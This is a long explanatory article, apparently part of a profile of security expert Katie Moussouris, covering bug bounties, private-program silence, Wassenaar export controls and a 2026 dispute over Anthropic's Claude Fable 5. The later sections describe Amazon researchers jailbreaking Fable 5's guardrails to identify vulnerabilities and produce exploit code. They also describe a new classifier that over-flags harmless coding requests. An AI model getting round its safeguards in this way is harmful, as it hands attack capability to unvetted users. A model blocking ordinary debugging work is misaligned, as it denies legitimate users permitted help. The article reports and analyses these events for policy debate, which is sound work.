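Luta's share of the later Defense Department work is harder to measure. In October 2016, the department awarded HackerOne and a competitor, Synack, contracts worth $7 million for up to 14 more challenges, according to FedScoop's *HackerOne, Synack win DOD contracts to expand bug bounty program*. Luta worked with HackerOne on some of these challenges. In a 2018 biography, Moussouris also took credit for helping to start Hack the Army and for advising on the department's VDP.

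Luta's most public job was for the video-call company Zoom, which hired it in the summer of 2019 to assess whether Zoom's private bounty programs, and the engineers behind them, could handle the reports they received. Luta was finishing the assessment when the pandemic led much of the world to use Zoom and hackers began examining it more closely. According to SecurityWeek's *Zoom Revamps Bug Bounty Program*, Zoom announced in April 2020 that Luta would help rebuild its bounty program. In *Luta Security and Zoom*, Moussouris (2020) asked hackers, including those who had decided not to report a flaw, for complaints about everything from the pay to the submission form. She also warned against raising bounties "to create the appearance of diligence".

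The work ended on 24 June. Luta Security reported that it had cut Zoom's bug cases by 37 percent in less than ten weeks and had left a plan for meeting the ISO standards. The figure is the firm's own, and the drop could reflect faster repairs or quicker rejection of weak reports. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, asked Moussouris to stay on as his security adviser.

### More hunters than fixers

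Hack the Pentagon worked partly because the department had people ready to fix the websites as reports came in. When members of Congress began proposing similar programs for other agencies, Moussouris asked the Senate subcommittee for fewer "Hack the x" bills until someone had checked whether each agency could handle such a program. She said bounties were producing more bug hunters but not necessarily more bug fixers.

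She also worries that big rewards pull people away from preventing flaws. In 2016, when the FBI was paying for a way into a locked iPhone, some people asked why Apple didn't offer $1 million for such flaws itself. Moussouris asked The New Inquiry's readers to imagine how many Apple engineers would still be at their desks the next day. She told the Senate that bounty hunters could earn more on average than software developers in many countries.

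Earnings probably vary widely around that average. The New Inquiry's interviewer cited figures from Bugcrowd, a HackerOne rival, showing that most of its payments went to a very small number of hunters. An ordinary tester who resigned to hunt bugs might earn very little. The danger to a company seems greater with its best engineers, whose departure would hurt it most.

Her work on prices drew on research at MIT's Sloan School of Management, where she was a visiting scholar. She worked with MIT researchers on a model of the market for unpatched flaws, which they presented in 2015 as the first to use system dynamics. This method, developed at MIT in the 1950s, simulates how quantities grow and shrink and how a change in one affects the others. It suits questions where a sensible step has delayed side effects.

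In a market for exploits, one such quantity would be the number of undiscovered flaws. Finders turn some flaws into reports, which vendors use to make patches, and others into exploits, which attackers stockpile. A patch can also shrink the stockpile if attackers had found the same flaw. The supply of skilled people matters too, because someone who hunts for flaws all day is not writing or testing software.

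If Apple did offer the $1 million, some finders would sell to it instead of to attackers, and more flaws would get patched. But a spy agency that badly wanted one flaw could offer $2 million for it, while Apple would owe $1 million to everyone who brought it something similar. Some of Apple's testers would also leave to hunt for flaws, so the next version of its software would contain more of them, and Apple would pay more for bugs it used to prevent.

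Microsoft had not tried to outbid attackers with its bounties, and Moussouris still thought defenders could not win that way. Unlike defenders, attackers pay for secrecy, so that a flaw stays useful for as long as possible. She cited leaked emails from the spyware company Hacking Team, in which a seller asked triple the price for an exclusive deal. Because much of this market is secret, any simulation of it has to rely partly on guesses about prices and stockpiles.

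The Senate hearing was about a $100,000 payment that Uber had made to hackers who had taken its customers' data. Uber had treated the payment as a bug bounty. Moussouris told the senators that there was a difference between paying $10,000 for a bug and $100,000 for a breach. If stealing data pays ten times as much as reporting the bug, hackers have a reason to steal it.

### Paying for silence

Many bounties are private, meaning the platform invites selected hackers and requires them to keep the program confidential. The software developer Palant (2018) objected in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it* that this takes away a hacker's main means of pressure. A hacker whom a company treats badly can normally warn others in public, but HackerOne and Bugcrowd both barred participants in private programs from discussing their experience. A company could then leave a flaw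 unfixed without its customers hearing about it.

In 2020 the magazine CSO investigated bug bounty platforms and concluded that they were selling silence because customers wanted it. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this conclusion in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*. Moussouris was among the experts who called the practice a "perversion" of disclosure. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, she again accused companies of using confidentiality agreements to keep flaws from the public, and she accepted that bounties had, in one sense, failed.

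She accepts some confidentiality. In another talk that Computer Weekly covered, she recommended penetration testing as a lower-risk way to find flaws, partly because it comes with non-disclosure agreements. The difference may be that a penetration tester is sure of a fee, while a bounty hunter agrees to keep quiet for only a chance of one. She called bounties an "optional incentive" that might or might not help an organisation find more flaws.

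Rice has defended private programs, including for companies that have no VDP. He said customers could have legal, regulatory and risk-management reasons for not opening their programs to everyone, according to G5 Cybersecurity's summary of the CSO investigation, *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say*. Those are fair reasons to start small, and a bank that has never dealt with hackers may learn more from twenty than from two thousand. But those reasons don't explain why the twenty hackers should have to stay silent if the bank never fixes what they find.

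HackerOne's general guidelines, which SecurityWeek described in 2018, did address that. A company normally had 30 days to deal with a report. If 180 days passed and the company could not or would not say when the finder might publish, the finder could publish anyway. The rule gives finders some of the leverage that Palant wanted, unless a private program's own terms override it.

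## What has she advised governments, and what does she say about AI?

In December 2013 the 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses, added "intrusion software" to their control list. They meant to control the spyware that companies sold to repressive governments, but their definition covered almost any program that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. That could include an exploit that a researcher writes to prove a flaw is real.

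The new entry covered the tools for making and delivering intrusion software and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical explanations. For example, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in receipt software made in Osaka would normally email the supplier an exploit and explain how it works. Under the 2013 wording, she might first have to apply for a licence and wait, while an attacker who knew of the same flaw would ignore the requirement. Moussouris said in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump* that the controls "would interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself".

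The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rules in May 2015. Companies, academics and members of Congress objected that it would hamper research and defence, and the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, according to *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Moussouris joined the talks in June 2016 as an expert on disclosure and on responding to attacks, alongside Iain Mulholland. In her December 2017 opinion piece for The Hill, *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that neither of them represented a US government department.

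American officials had promised to push for removing the intrusion-software controls entirely. They did not succeed, as the Export Compliance Training Institute notes, but they won exceptions in December 2017. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes these exceptions, which let people share information across borders for vulnerability disclosure and incident response without a licence. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change and credited Moussouris with an active part in it. It is hard to say how much of the result was due to her, since the officials did the negotiating.

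The United States took almost four more years to write the change into its own rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. DLA Piper (2021) set out the new definition of "vulnerability disclosure", which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The exemption therefore allows the researcher in Boston to send her exploit to Osaka, but it would not cover selling the same exploit to a foreign spy agency.

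### Testimony and advisory boards

Moussouris testified to Congress again in May 2021, three years after asking the Senate for fewer "Hack the x" bills. This House hearing on software supply chains followed the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in an update that thousands of organisations installed.

She has also sat on three federal advisory bodies. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate serious incidents and recommend changes. Moussouris was a member for its first review, which examined a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of what they do. Her membership ended no later than January 2025, when the department dismissed everyone then on the board.

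The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board advises NIST, the federal standards agency, on protecting government computer systems. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee advises the Commerce Department on export controls for computers and software.

Older biographies list all three roles as current. Her biography in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, from June 2026, lists only the Commerce committee as current. It describes the review board as a past role and omits the NIST board. Moussouris was therefore advising the Commerce Department on export controls when she criticized one of its decisions that month.

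### Two AI models and an export order

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong guardrails, which make a model refuse or redirect requests judged dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's guardrails (a jailbreak) that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

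Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his letter covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, because US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even within the country. The controls applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

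Anthropic privately sent Moussouris the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion, which she published on 15 June. She argued that the behaviour in the paper was "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security", not a guardrail bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, she said, and a model that refused to help would be worse at protecting software. She added that many other models could already do the same or soon would, including foreign ones not subject to American orders. The controls would therefore deprive defenders of a tool while attackers could still use many others.

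She also signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it, and the other signatories included Wysopal, who had brought her into @stake, and Vixie, the engineer from the DNS case. The letter had more than 40 signatures on Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 by the next afternoon. SC Media reported that the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it named several rivals that could do what had alarmed the government.

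Stamos also told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that an attacker could use a particular flaw. He said only the restricted Mythos models could turn such proofs into complete attacks that ran without human help. If he was right, Amazon's researchers had got past a guardrail without reaching the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the paper, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence about it than it seems. They could vouch for what other models can do and how much defenders rely on them, but she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the evidence itself.

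### The administration's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware also reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that Fable was "Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, the public would have Mythos. Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and needed regulation. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused.

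A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had found that other public models could discover the same minor, already known flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

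Sacks had a point about the design. When one model serves both the public and a small group of vetted specialists, only the guardrails separate the two versions, and a government can reasonably worry before they fail completely. His argument explains why a serious jailbreak would matter, but it does not show that Amazon had found one. A White House spokesperson told Wong (2026), in The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, that the jailbreak "was very serious" and that the details were classified. Moussouris could judge only the paper she had received, and officials may have known something that was not in it.

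Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did drive the decision, then much of the public argument, including Moussouris's part, did not address the real reason for it.

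Some critics of the order did not oppose all export controls. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be right but needed a transparent process and consistent standards. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, which said his action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers.

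### How well does the Wassenaar comparison hold?

Moussouris compared the order with the 2013 rules. Both times, she wrote, officials meant to stop attackers but hurt defenders. Others compared it with the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption as a munition. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of encryption code and a warning that the shirt was illegal to export, and Moussouris joked about making a new version for Fable 5. Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, made the same comparison in an interview for *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Swire also thought the administration really wanted to block everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available.

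The comparison works well for the harm to defenders but less well as a guide to what the government should do instead. Negotiators could fix the Wassenaar wording because disclosure has a recognisable recipient, as when the researcher in Boston writes to the company that makes the software. An AI model usually receives only the code and the request, and the supplier in Osaka and a thief who has copied its code can make identical requests. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, pointed out that an attacker could use the technique in the Amazon paper to spot flaws. An exemption for defensive use would therefore require some way to identify who is asking. Anthropic could do this for Mythos because it vetted the users, but not for a model open to the public.

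Moussouris's stronger argument is that attackers did not need Fable 5. Anthropic later tested this and found that eight other models, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the open letter's signers had already made a similar claim based on their daily use of such models.

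### Was she independent?

Moussouris told Wong that Anthropic was not paying her. The attack on her independence was political. Axios wrote that Anthropic had enlisted an expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", and that this had made matters worse. Axios put the phrase in quotation marks but did not name the speaker or Moussouris. Kahn identified her as the expert and attributed the phrase to Axios's unnamed source. Neither article gave evidence about her politics, which would have no bearing on the paper's contents.

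The accounts also disagree about when she became involved. Axios placed it after the models had gone offline, which makes it look as though Anthropic was recruiting a defender. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* put the request before the order. Her own post fits the iTnews account better, since she wrote that nobody had expected an export control when Anthropic sent her the paper.

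Better reasons for some caution are that Anthropic chose her and decided what to show her, and that her views on helping defenders were well known. Her firm also sells help with handling vulnerabilities, as her post mentioned, though it is not obvious that either outcome of the dispute would bring it more work.

Her description of the paper also differs from Anthropic's on one point. She mentioned only scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. These may be the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack again. But someone who read only her post would not have known that the paper included an exploit.

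### Could Anthropic fix it?

Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic still tried to fix it by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon paper in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July.

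So her first claim was too strong, at least if fixing the behaviour means stopping that technique. Her second claim was better supported. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can tell how serious the problem is.

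The parking company's fix did not have this drawback. Once its site checks who is requesting a receipt, it blocks strangers without the real customer noticing. The classifier has to infer people's intent from what they type, so it will block some programmers who are fixing their own code.

Those programmers still get an answer, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in the Amazon paper. Defenders therefore lose less, but it is also hard to see what the new block keeps from an attacker. The repair ended the dispute with the government, but it is much less clear whether it made anyone safer.

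Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take and how easily others could obtain the technique. Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, Moussouris's old employer, where researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is starting to handle jailbreaks much as software companies handle vulnerabilities, with a public reporting channel and a form of triage.

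### When finding flaws gets cheap

In her October 2026 article *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris argued that the bottleneck in dealing with vulnerabilities is now triage and repair, not discovery, and that AI tools still need guidance from experts.

Mozilla's experience shows how fast the number of bugs found with AI can grow. Stokel-Walker reported that Mozilla used an Anthropic model to find 22 security-sensitive bugs, which it fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser. With the stronger Mythos Preview, it found 271, which it fixed in version 150. Mozilla has engineers who know the browser well and could make the repairs. A firm with two programmers that received 271 reports, some of them wrong, might spend months working out which ones to worry about. Moussouris was warning companies about this problem long before AI made it worse.

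She also wrote that embargoes now leak more easily. An embargo works only if no outsider discovers or deduces the flaw before the last vendor has a patch, and capable AI models make both more likely. The companies may then have to choose between publishing before every vendor is ready and keeping a secret that attackers already know. A shorter embargo would help with the second problem, but only for vendors that can patch quickly.

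Companies that pay for reports have reacted differently. Intel has ended its paid bounties, Google has paused part of its program, and Microsoft has kept paying. Intel's and Google's decisions fit Moussouris's argument if reports were arriving faster than their staff could handle them. The decisions would also make sense if the companies could now find more flaws themselves and saw less reason to pay outsiders for them. Either way, outsiders will keep finding flaws in their products, and someone at each company will still have to read the reports and fix the flaws.
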